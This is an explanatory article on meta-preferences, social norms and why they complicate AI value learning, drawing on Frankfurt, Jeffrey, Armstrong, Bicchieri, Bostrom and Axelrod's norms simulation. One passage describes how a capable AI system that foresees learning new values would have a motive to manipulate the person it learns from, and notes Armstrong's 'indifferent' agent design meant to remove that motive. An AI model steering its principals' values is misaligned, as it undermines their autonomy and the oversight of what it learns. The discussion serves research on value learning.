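# Preferences about norms and about one's own preferences, and the difficulty they make for value learning

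## Preferences, norms and the task of learning what a person values

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has one, and so does a woman who thinks she ought to care more about people far away. Philosophers and economists have written about such higher-order preferences since at least the 1970s, mainly in work on free will and rationality. They have since become a problem for artificial intelligence research, particularly value learning, the attempt to build a system that works out what a person values and then acts on it. Some of the preferences such a system finds will be about the person's other preferences. The system could treat these like any others, use them to correct the rest, or ignore them, and each choice yields a different account of what the person values. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of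 Humanity Institute in Oxford, has done much of the technical work on that choice.

### Preferences and utility functions

The word "preference" has a narrower sense in this literature than in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a particular person's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Liking tea more than coffee is a preference in this sense, though merely liking tea is not, and the person who has it need not claim that tea is better in any impersonal sense. The things compared can be drinks, careers, one's own acts or whole courses of history. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) treats preferences, values and morals as the same thing at this level, since each ranks some state of the world or course of action above another. People tend to regard their values and morals as more fundamental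 and as binding on everybody, and he uses their meta-preferences to capture that difference.

A person's preferences are coherent when they meet two conditions. They must be complete: of any two options, the person ranks one above the other or holds them equally good. And they must be transitive: whoever finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Coherence matters because it allows a numerical summary. A utility function u assigns a number to each option in such a way that

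u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

No such function exists for preferences that break either condition. For a finite list of options, the two conditions are also enough, because each option can be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well, because only the order matters. Measuring how much more she likes tea requires further evidence, usually her choices between gambles, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If she is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or water, coffee's score should be halfway between the other two.

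The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Her preferences can also cost her money if she will always pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. She loses money only if she keeps paying, and a collector who noticed what was happening might well stop. Even then, no utility function would fit her preferences, and an AI system choosing among many possible outcomes for her would have no highest-ranked stamp to aim for.

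### How a machine might learn values

Nobody knows how to write a human utility function by hand. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls the direct coding of values a very challenging task and contrasts it with value learning, in which an artificial agent learns its values from its programmers, other people or its surroundings. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, points out that there is no satisfactory definition of what the agent should learn, a difficulty that comes before any engineering. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats value learning as a way of defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system, and assumes unlimited computing power and any number of questions to a human. Meta-preferences pose a problem of definition in this sense, because more computing power does not help until somebody has settled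 what would count as a right answer.

Value learning draws in practice on two families of methods. One of them, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens to an agent, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that rule and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Suppose a woman cycles to work along the river although the main road is two minutes shorter. Her route looks like a mistake if the system assumes she cares only about speed, but it makes sense if she also cares about quiet. Her choices on wet days and on days when she is late narrow the possibilities further. Once the system has a reward function that accounts for most of her choices, it can plan a route for her in a city she has never visited. This inference assumes that she chooses fairly well, given what she wants. If she has never heard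 of the main road, the system will infer a love of rivers that she may not have, and her behaviour alone cannot show whether she prefers the river or does not know the other route.

Preference-based training begins instead with comparisons that people make on request. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and fit to these judgements a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The standard reward model uses a formula that bears the names of Bradley and Terry. If answers i and j have scores r_i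 and r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula produces a ranking from any set of comparisons, even when no ranking is consistent with all of them. Given the stamp collector's three choices, one for each pair, the best fit assigns all three stamps the same score. The model therefore treats her as indifferent among them, although she has a definite preference in every pair. Lambert acknowledges that measured preferences may not be transitive, that people's preferences drift with experience (even while they label a long run of examples), and that a single score at best compresses something with many dimensions.

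### Four defects in human values

Either method would work fairly well for a person whose ranking was coherent and settled. But Armstrong repeatedly describes real human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable, and he means something different by each word.

Values are contradictory when someone has firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) gives the example of a dieter who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. An observer can find evidence for both desires. The dieter sometimes eats bacon, or longs to, but he also feels sad when he gains weight, is ashamed of his lack of discipline, and takes steps in advance to keep bacon out of reach. A reader who commented on Armstrong's definitions objected that a taste for food and a wish to be thin could be two components of one consistent utility function. That is true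 of anyone who trades the two off at a steady rate. But someone who puts bacon first at breakfast and slimness first when he weighs himself has no steady rate, and giving him one requires a further decision.

Underdefined values are those on which a person has no strong opinion, so their answer depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the same dieter has never thought about liposuction. He opposes it if told that it lets lazy people cheat, but supports it if told that it lets efficient people optimise. This example is imaginary, but surveys show the same effect. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 poll of Americans. When asked first about communist journalists, 36% agreed that they could report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists could do the same in the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed,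 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions determined the answer about communist journalists for more than a third of them.

These people have incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that reflection would fill in exactly one way, those it could fill in several ways, and those it could not fill at all, such as a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. In the first kind, a learner has something to discover. Armstrong's dieter seems to belong to the second, because he might come to hold any of several views of liposuction and there is no hidden fact about which one is his.

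Armstrong calls values changeable, meaning that they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, new information or a new role in life. Someone who cared little for quiet neighbourhoods may come to value them after having a child. He suspects that people do not notice most of these shifts in themselves. The reader who defended the dieter objected that a person who values food above his weight, grows fat, falls ill and then reverses the order has simply learned something. Economists have taken a similar line since 1977, when a paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker explained addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising by changes in prices, income and information, with underlying preferences held fixed. This explanation fits the man who fell ill, but it is less convincing for someone who adopts the opinions of new friends without learning any new fact. If underlying preferences are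 fixed, the idea of training one's own taste also makes little sense.

Because a person's values can change, others can manipulate them. A clinic that sells liposuction can describe the procedure in whichever way makes people more likely to want it. A capable AI system could do the same with more skill, and it might have a reason to. Armstrong argues that an agent that acts on its present values, and foresees that it will learn different ones, has a motive to steer what it learns. He offers a design for an "indifferent" agent that lacks this motive. Forbidding the system to learn from anything it could influence would not remove the difficulty. Many of a person's future values depend on accidents, such as who raises a subject first and in what terms. Armstrong observes that without some process that lets such accidents in, the values remain underdefined and the system has nothing definite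 to pursue.

He also gives an example of how one might settle a conflict in a person's values. To decide whether people's drunken behavior reveals what they truly value, he suggests asking whether they want it to. If their drunk and sober values differ, somebody must decide how much the drunk ones count, and will probably be sober when deciding. Any rule for making a person's values consistent relies on a view about which of them matter, and the person may have views on that too.

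### A man who wishes he had no prejudice

Martin, a hypothetical recruiter for a small firm, feels an aversion to applicants with foreign accents, and it shows in his shortlists. He dislikes this about himself and wishes the aversion would go away. The aversion is a first-order preference about the people he works with, and the wish is a meta-preference because its object is the aversion. Applying inverse reinforcement learning to his shortlists would yield a reward for native accents, and so would fitting a reward model to his choices between pairs of applicants. The wish leaves weaker evidence, such as a remark to a friend, some shame after an interview, or perhaps a request that a colleague run the first round by email. Lambert mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences over their own preferences, and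 he adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not reflect this view. In that method, judges compare answers but are not asked whether they approve of their own taste in answers.

Martin probably got his wish from the people he knows, who have a norm against judging applicants by their accents. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or punish violations. Norms can make choices hard to interpret even when nobody wishes to be different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a host offers a dinner guest, Erna, the last apple in the basket, and she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. A utility function over fruit alone would have to rank the apple both below and above nothing, because it leaves out the rule Erna is following about last pieces. Martin has absorbed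 his norm more deeply, since he has come to want the attitude it demands and would want it even if nobody were watching. Norms can also make people wish to be less kind. A man who grew up among people who expect hostility to outsiders may feel ashamed of his own friendliness and wish to be rid of it.

If a system is to help Martin choose staff, it has to decide how to treat his aversion. It could give the aversion the full weight that his behaviour suggests, and help him do efficiently what he is ashamed of doing. It could disregard the aversion because he disowns it, but that lets one of his attitudes overrule another, and the same policy would disregard the other man's friendliness. Or it could reduce the aversion's weight, but then it needs a way to decide by how much. Meta-preferences are not firmer evidence, because they are not free of the four defects either. Armstrong thinks that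 most people have given such questions so little thought that their opinions on them are even more open to chance influences than their ordinary opinions. He offers no data for this, though it fits his observation that people are most changeable on the matters they have considered least. Martin might lose his wish to be rid of the aversion if he worked in a different office, or he might want both to be free of prejudice and to trust his instincts about people. It remains unclear what a learner should take a person to value when some of that person's preferences are about what the others ought to be.

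## What a preference about preferences is

Most later writers on higher-order preference take their vocabulary from Harry Frankfurt's paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have some first-order desire a second-order desire. He was writing about free will and wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. He thought that persons care which of their desires move them to act, whereas a common answer is that persons can reason. To state his view exactly, he needed a narrower notion than second-order desire.

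Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt their craving himself. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, his desire to want it is therefore irrelevant to his will, which is Frankfurt's word for the first-order desire that moves a person to act. By contrast, someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work hopes that the desire to concentrate will be the one that moves her. Frankfurt calls her attitude a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2019) that also uses the concentration example, a person with a second-order volition must already have the first-order desire. The woman does want to concentrate, though perhaps too weakly to get anything done.

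Frankfurt describes three addicts to show what the volition adds. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully claim that what moves him is "a force other than his own", a phrase of Frankfurt's that Rostbøll (2004) quotes in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. The wanton addict may have the same two desires in the same strengths, but he does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals, young children and some adults as wantons, and he allows that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt says that his will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him. Rostbøll finds two ideas of freedom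 here, being able to have a different will and having the will one wants, and complains that Frankfurt does not distinguish them.

A value learner doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it does have to distinguish the three men, who may all take the same drug in the same doses at the same hours. Inverse reinforcement learning would give them the same reward function. The evidence that separates them is what they say about the craving, how they feel after giving in, and what they would pay for a cure. Gary Watson objected that a person could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions, and others feared an infinite regress to higher orders. These objections concern the authority of such attitudes and don't affect the definitions.

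### Ranking preferences as propositions

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher known for his work on decision theory, carried Frankfurt's idea over from desires to preferences in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). He already had a theory in which the things people rank are propositions. In *Decision*, a later restatement of that theory, Jeffrey points out that someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she cannot affect the weather. What she ranks is the truth of "tomorrow will be sunny". The place of a proposition X in her ranking depends on its desirability,

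des X = E(u | X),

which is the utility she expects on the supposition that X is true. To find it, she takes every way in which X could be true, and averages their utilities according to how probable each is, given X. She prefers X to Y when des X is greater than des Y.

"I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so it too can have a place in the ranking. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the device that makes this explicit. Jeffrey adds to the language a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences into a third, much as "if" and "then" do. A smoker's first-order preference is

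smoke Pref abstain,

and her preference about it is

(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain).

The second line does not contradict the first, even though it contains the words "abstain Pref smoke", because they are only part of what it claims. Someone who claims that the match will be cancelled if it rains has not claimed that it will rain. Likewise, the smoker who would prefer to prefer abstaining has not claimed that she does prefer it.

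Some invented numbers show that one utility function can produce both preferences. The smoker is thinking about tomorrow and sees three possibilities.

| Tomorrow | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking, and smokes | 80% | 6 |
| She prefers smoking, but abstains | 15% | 1 |
| She prefers abstaining, and abstains | 5% | 10 |

Smoking has a desirability of 6. Abstaining could be miserable, with a desirability of 1, or pleasant, with a desirability of 10. The miserable case is three times as likely, so the desirability of abstaining is (0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.20 = 3.25, and she prefers smoking. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of (0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.95, or about 5.2, and preferring to abstain has a desirability of 10. Her ranking is therefore consistent even though she prefers smoking and would much rather be someone who prefers abstaining.

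The example works only if she thinks she might prefer abstaining and cares about more than whether she smokes. If she gave preferring to abstain a probability of zero, there would be nothing to average. Now suppose smoking were worth 6 to her and abstaining 3, whatever she preferred at the time. Preferring to smoke would then average about 5.5 and preferring to abstain 3, because she usually smokes when she prefers to. Someone who cares only about outcomes, and whose preferences affect only how she acts, will approve of the preferences she has. To be an unwilling smoker, she has to mind the preference itself or something that comes with it, such as the misery of resisting. Martin, the recruiter who wishes he had no aversion to foreign accents, plainly minds the aversion itself, since he would be ashamed of it even in a month when nobody applied.

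Jeffrey's version also makes some distinctions easier to draw. Martin could prefer native accents, prefer foreign ones, or be indifferent. He ranks indifference first, so he wants to lose one preference without gaining its opposite. Jeffrey's version also distinguishes Frankfurt's doctor from the smoker. The doctor ranks "I crave the drug and do not take it" above "I do not crave it", but he never wants to be someone who, all things considered, prefers taking the drug. A system that treated his wish as approval of the craving and ordered him the drug would have misunderstood him. In this respect, Jeffrey's preferences among preferences are closer to Frankfurt's volitions than to his second-order desires. They also concern one comparison at a time, whereas Amartya Sen, writing in the same decade, had people rank entire orderings.

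### Content, form, weight and procedure

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count preferences about one's future preferences as meta-preferences too. This broad notion covers wishes that a learner would have to handle in quite different ways, so it helps to sort them by what would have to change in the person for each wish to come true.

Many preferences about preferences concern what a person wants, as when someone wants to be more generous or to lose a taste for gossip. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* includes in this category what he calls unendorsed factors. An unendorsed factor is anything that can cause a person to reach a particular decision and that the person does not want to have. Martin's aversion is one, and so is the worry that makes a nervous traveller reject a good flight.

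Other preferences about preferences concern weight. A man who thinks his short-term wants should count for less still wants to enjoy his dinner, but he wants to give up that enjoyment more often when it conflicts with something else. Weight is worth distinguishing from content, even though the line between them can seem thin. A preference with no weight is effectively absent, and becoming "more generous" might just mean giving more weight to a generosity one already has. But a miser who has never had a generous impulse, and wishes he had, has no generosity to give more weight to. A learner that can only multiply the weights of existing preferences can't help him, because zero times any number is zero. Someone has to supply a new preference, and decide who should benefit from it and how much he should give.

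A wish to be consistent concerns the form of one's preferences, not their objects. Armstrong calls such requirements decision desiderata, properties that people want their decision process to have but that it lacks. The stamp collector could remove the cycle in her preferences by reversing any one of the three, and a wish for consistency gives her no reason to choose one reversal over another. Armstrong admits that he cannot sharply separate desiderata from unendorsed factors, and gives inconsistency over time as an example. Suppose a student resolves on Monday to start an essay on Thursday, then on Thursday puts it off until the weekend. She may mind that she does not stick to her own rankings, which would be a complaint about form. Or she may mind that the comfort of the present hour influences her so much, in which case time itself is an unendorsed factor. One could ask her whether she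 would be satisfied to be consistently lazy, planning on Monday to start at the weekend and then doing so. If she would, her complaint was about form.

The remaining group concerns the procedure that settles conflicts. Some people want their considered opinions to decide, or want to sleep on every large purchase. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields equate serving a person with satisfying their idealised preferences, usually defined as the ones the person would have after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. They reply that these requirements are meta-preferences too. Somebody may feel that her true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of her life, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Putting her through a week of calm reflection and acting on the result would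 impose someone else's procedure on her.

A preference about weight and a preference about procedure can lead to the same choices for years before they lead to different ones. Suppose two women each expect that, on reflection, they would put family before career. One wants family to outweigh career, while the other wants to do whatever she would decide on reflection. If both reflect and choose career, the first will regard her conclusion as a failure and the second will act on it. Franklin and colleagues also describe "preference-change preferences", which are about how preferences are formed, such as a wish not to acquire any through subliminal advertising. These too are about procedure, as are some wishes that apply only if a certain event occurs. A person can hold several kinds at once about the same matter. The dieter might want to like bacon less, want slimness to count for more at breakfast,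 and want not to make decisions about food while he is hungry.

### Attitudes that resemble meta-preferences

A woman short of money wishes she liked cheap food. Her wish has the form of a meta-preference, and Jeffrey's method would rank it like any other, but she has it only because she wants more money. If her employer doubled her pay, the wish would disappear. It amounts to a first-order preference for having more money, together with a belief that liking cheap food would help. A learner that treated the wish as an independent judgement on her tastes would count the money twice, once as something she wants and again as a reason to rate expensive food lower.

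The standard example, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, is less clear than writers usually assume. If he wouldn't mind craving harmless cigarettes, he wants to lose the craving for the sake of his health. If he would still object to being ruled by a habit, his wish is partly independent of health. Most smokers probably have both reasons, and "I wish I didn't want these" expresses both.

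Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman makes the instrumental case harder. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, the salesman makes himself like the useless extras his brand offers so that he can sell more of them. When he later loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of those extras, but he remembers how he acquired the taste and chooses not to act on it. Millgram concludes that the taste was never a genuine desire, because it lacked the connections to the rest of the salesman's thinking that a genuine preference has. That may be right about the salesman, but it does not follow that every preference acquired for instrumental reasons is spurious. Someone might learn to like opera to please her husband and keep buying tickets long after the divorce, when the taste is as much hers as any other. A value learner therefore has to judge the wish to have a preference separately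 from the preference that results.

Conflict between two first-order preferences is easier to recognise. The dieter's desires for bacon and for a slim figure are about his breakfast and his body. Frankfurt's wanton shows that a person can have such a conflict without any view about which desire should win. The dieter's shame at his lack of discipline is harder to interpret. He need not dislike his taste for bacon, and might refuse a pill that would remove it, since he enjoys a rasher at Christmas. He objects to how often he gives in to the taste. His shame is therefore evidence of a further preference, about how much influence that taste should have on what he does. A system that took the shame for another desire to be slim would misread him and would be inclined to offer him the pill.

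Long-term goals are often mistaken for meta-preferences because both oppose the temptation of the moment. But a goal such as saving for a house is about the house, not about the person's own preferences. Franklin and colleagues usefully distinguish successful self-regulation, which privileges long-term goals over short-term pleasures, from the meta-preference, which is the person's view about which of these should win and how much to give up for it. A lawyer who has postponed every holiday for twenty years may wish that he cared less about his pension and more about enjoying this afternoon. His meta-preference then favours the short-term want, and anyone who inferred it from his long-term plans would conclude the opposite.

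Beliefs about what is good are the hardest to separate from meta-preferences, because people report both in the same words. A woman who says she ought to care more about people far away may be stating a moral opinion that she has no particular wish to live up to, or she may want to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional way of distinguishing the two, which is by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is directed at making the world fit it. If she believes that distance makes no moral difference, an argument that it does should change her mind. A wish to care more might survive that argument. It should also lead her to do something, such as reading about those people's lives. If she is relieved whenever an opportunity to act on it falls through, she was probably only stating an opinion.

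A person's preferences about their own preferences can conflict with their beliefs about what is good. Consider a man with a strict upbringing who dislikes his own pleasure in fine clothes. On reflection, he judges that the pleasure is harmless and that he would be better off without his discomfort, which is left over from his upbringing. He still wishes he did not enjoy the clothes, but his belief about what is good supports the enjoyment. David Lewis equated valuing a thing with desiring to desire it, an account that has difficulty accommodating such a man. Some philosophers go further and hold that preferences are a kind of belief, so on their view he has two beliefs that disagree. The practical difficulty for a value learner remains, because an answer to "would you rather not enjoy this?" may express either the wish or the judgment.

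### Politeness and the second-largest slice of cake

Armstrong's everyday example of a third-order preference begins with a well-known story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She returns to say that there is also cherry. "In that case," he replies, "I'll have the blueberry." The story is funny because he breaks a rule that nearly everyone accepts: a choice between two things should not depend on whether a third, which one is not going to choose, is available. Wanting one's choices to obey this rule is a meta-preference about form.

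Suppose there are three slices of cake on a plate and a guest takes the second-largest so as not to seem greedy. If someone else had already taken the largest, her slice would have been the biggest one left, and she would have taken the smallest instead. Her choice between two slices depends on a third that she would not have taken, which is what made Morgenbesser ridiculous, but her choice is perfectly reasonable. She accepts the rule against such choices in general but approves of breaking it here. Armstrong describes her approval as a meta-meta-preference, which favors her polite choice over the meta-preference for consistent choices.

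A decision theorist may answer that the guest has broken no rule. In *Decision*, Jeffrey considers someone who would rather gain $1,000 by work than by theft, and accommodates him by treating the money earned and the money stolen as different outcomes. We can do the same with the cake. Taking a slice when a bigger one is left is one outcome, and taking the same slice when it is the biggest is a different, ruder outcome. With this distinction, the guest is consistent and seems to need no third-order preference to excuse her.

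But splitting outcomes in this way would also excuse Morgenbesser. Blueberry pie in a restaurant that has cherry could be a different outcome from blueberry pie in one that doesn't, and with fine enough distinctions no choice would break the rule. Somebody has to decide which differences count. Most people would count greed but not the availability of cherry pie, and in doing so they endorse one influence on their choices and reject another. Armstrong expects that a system that insists on fitting a reward function to human choices will need ridiculous theories to do so, and that people will disown many of the factors in those theories. In his example, a person has to explain that the position of Venus has no effect on how he feels about cigarettes. Splitting outcomes therefore doesn't remove the endorsement, though it may now look like a second-order preference about factors instead of a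 third-order preference about a rule.

The order of a preference can therefore depend on how one describes the case. Armstrong treats a wish for consistent choices as an ordinary meta-preference, while Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, call the desire for consistency in one's ethics a third-order preference. These can both be right, because Franklin and colleagues have in mind people who settle conflicts among their preferences differently from day to day, depending on who is present and how the issue came up. Wanting to settle those conflicts consistently is a preference about one's meta-preferences.

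Armstrong's other third-order case is less clear. He says a desire to avoid procrastination is good unless it reduces imagination too much, and suggests that a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the second-order preference against procrastinating. But wanting to be imaginative is not itself a third-order preference. A novelist who wants to have more ideas and waste less time may just have two competing wishes of the same order about her own mind. She has a third-order preference if she wants her dislike of procrastination to have less influence on how she spends her mornings, because that dislike is already a preference about other preferences. Armstrong allows only one order above this, since he thinks the process might not converge with arbitrarily many levels. He gives no example of a fourth-order preference, and it is hard to think of one that anybody holds.

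## How norms produce preferences about what one ought to prefer

People seldom arrive at preferences about their preferences by reflection alone. Martin's wish to lose his aversion to foreign accents came from people who disapprove of such aversions, and the polite guest learned from others that taking the largest slice is greedy. A rule about conduct can evidently turn into a wish about what one wants. How that happens depends partly on what a norm is, which theorists disagree about.

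### What makes a rule a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow it. A rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule, know that it applies there, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough other people follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation. The second is that they believe enough others expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that those others might reward or punish them.

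These conditions distinguish norms from habits. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect their neighbours to do so, but they would wear them whatever their neighbours did. The conditions also distinguish social norms from moral ones, which in Bicchieri's view demand an unconditional commitment. Someone with a moral objection to killing does not drop it on learning that others kill. She concedes, however, that the testimony of concentration camp survivors shows how fragile such commitments can be.

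A norm in this sense can exist even if nobody is ever seen to obey it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and be owed something, and they hunted in secret to avoid sharing the meat. An observer who counted gifts would have concluded that the Ik had no such norms. A norm can also persist when most people who obey it dislike it. In another of Bicchieri's examples, many women in a community would rather not wear a veil, but each takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction and assumes that they expect her to wear one too. Mistakes about other people's attitudes are common. Every landlord interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would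 be.

Other philosophers make approval part of the definition. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood hold that a norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of its members judge that one must act in a certain way, and a significant proportion know that others judge so. On this account, if hardly anyone in the community privately thinks that women must wear the veil, there is no norm, only a widespread belief that there is one. Bicchieri holds that this belief is enough, provided that it leads people to prefer to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* places her account among those that treat norms as self-fulfilling expectations, though on her account expectations sustain a norm only if people also have this conditional preference.

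The definition of a norm affects what a value learner may infer from one. On the attitude account, a norm's existence implies that many people approve of what it requires, whereas on Bicchieri's account it implies only that they have certain beliefs about one another and are willing to comply. Her account also doesn't easily explain norms against envy or prejudice, because she takes norms to govern actions that people can control. People can't simply decide to stop envying a neighbour, and the neighbour may never find out. The attitude account explains these norms better, since people can judge that one must not be envious as easily as they can judge that one must not steal.

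### Five attitudes to the same norm

Suppose the fishermen of a village share large catches with neighbours who have caught nothing. One of them, Tomas, shares because the others do and would talk about him if he didn't. His preference comes from a norm, but it is about his own acts, so it is a first-order preference.

Tomas may also want his neighbours to share. This is a separate attitude, since a man who lands his catch after dark to avoid sharing it can still resent others for doing the same. Or Tomas may think the arrangement foolish and want the village to set up an insurance fund instead. He would then prefer a different norm while still following the present one.

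The village might also have a rule that nobody should envy a neighbour's luck. If Tomas accepts it, he thinks envy is wrong, including his own. But he may not particularly want to change, like the woman who says she ought to care more about people far away and does nothing about it. A meta-preference often begins with accepting a norm about attitudes, but that acceptance can remain an opinion.

Finally, Tomas may hand over the fish grudgingly and wish he did it gladly. He wants to want what the norm requires, which is a meta-preference in the full sense.

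Tomas could share the same fish under any of the five attitudes, but each calls for a different kind of help. A system designed to help him might remind him when he owes somebody a share, tell him who has been cheating, help him draft a proposal for the insurance fund, point out his envy, or introduce him to the families who eat what he gives away. Each of these would be useless or unwelcome if he had only one of the other attitudes.

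### From other people's anger to one's own disapproval

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) sketches how people could go from merely complying with norms to having preferences about their own preferences. They first learn to predict, before they act, whether someone they harm would be angry with them on finding out. The victim's friends may also be angry, so people learn to predict their reactions too.

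Within a group, these scattered reactions become norms through open or tacit agreement, over which powerful people have more influence. The norms usually require people to punish violators, for example by gossip or exclusion. Knowing a norm then becomes useful because it lets people predict how the whole group will react.

The warning can then persist after its original purpose is gone. Bostrom uses "intrinsification" for a process in which something that reliably predicts a later reward comes to be valued for its own sake. A boy who avoids lying because lies get him into trouble may grow into a man who dislikes lying even when nobody could find out. His remorse is the disapproval he once expected from others, now directed at himself.

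Norms can also apply to motives. People who rely on someone want to know how he will behave when they aren't watching, and his motives are a better guide to that than his behaviour in their presence. Bostrom observes that people respond to attitudes and character traits as well as to conduct, since attitudes tend to show, though true motives are often hard to establish. A community may go further and regard a person who behaves well only from fear of punishment as morally defective, because it expects him to care about the people the rule protects.

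A requirement of this kind can produce a meta-preference almost by logic. Actions alone can satisfy a rule against theft, but not a rule that a man should care about the victim. If he does not care and wants to meet the requirement, he has to want to care. At first he may want this only because he fears that others will notice his coldness. His wish would then resemble that of the woman short of money who wishes she liked cheap food, and it would disappear with the threat of being noticed. But intrinsification could act on this wish as it did on the boy's avoidance of lies, so that the man comes to want to care for its own sake.

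Bostrom sets this out as a series of numbered propositions and reports no experiments. Armstrong's account of the same origin is shorter and claims even less. In his story, evolution began with creatures that had instincts but no goals, such as baby turtles that crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. It then produced planners, which needed preferences to choose between plans, and later creatures that could model themselves and one another, perhaps because they had to tell lies and detect them. Humans developed norms and ways of violating them, and as a side effect began to have preferences about which norms and preferences there should be. Armstrong offers this as inspiration, says it isn't accurate, and tells readers they may skip it. Unlike Bostrom, he doesn't explain how a rule about acts comes to apply to motives.

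### Whether punishment can sustain itself

Bostrom's sequence cannot start unless people reliably punish violations, and punishing someone takes effort and makes enemies. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, published a well-known simulation of this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it and describe its rules in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty simulated agents get repeated opportunities to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each opportunity has a known chance, S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

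Each agent has two traits. Boldness is the highest chance of being seen at which it will still defect, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After every four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies and those with the lowest leave none, with occasional random mutations. A defector gains 3 points but loses 171 if all nineteen others punish it. The norm collapses anyway, because an agent that leaves the punishing to others saves 2 points each time and is protected just as well.

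Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm that requires people to enforce another norm. Agents could now also punish anyone who saw a defection and didn't punish it, which again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. The norm held in all five of his 100-generation runs. Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

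When a defection is unlikely to be seen, an agent who does see it can do better by ignoring it than by punishing it, even if every other agent is as vengeful as possible. Each of the eighteen agents besides him and the defector has probability S of catching him ignoring it and taking 9 points from him, so he can expect to lose roughly 18 × 9 × S = 162 × S points. He would lose 2 points by punishing the defector, so ignoring the defection is better for him whenever S is below 2/162, or about 1.2%. As agents become timid, the few remaining defections are the ones that almost nobody can see, and agents can safely ignore them. Vengefulness then declines, and boldness returns. If defection stops altogether, vengefulness no longer affects anybody's score and can drift downwards by chance.

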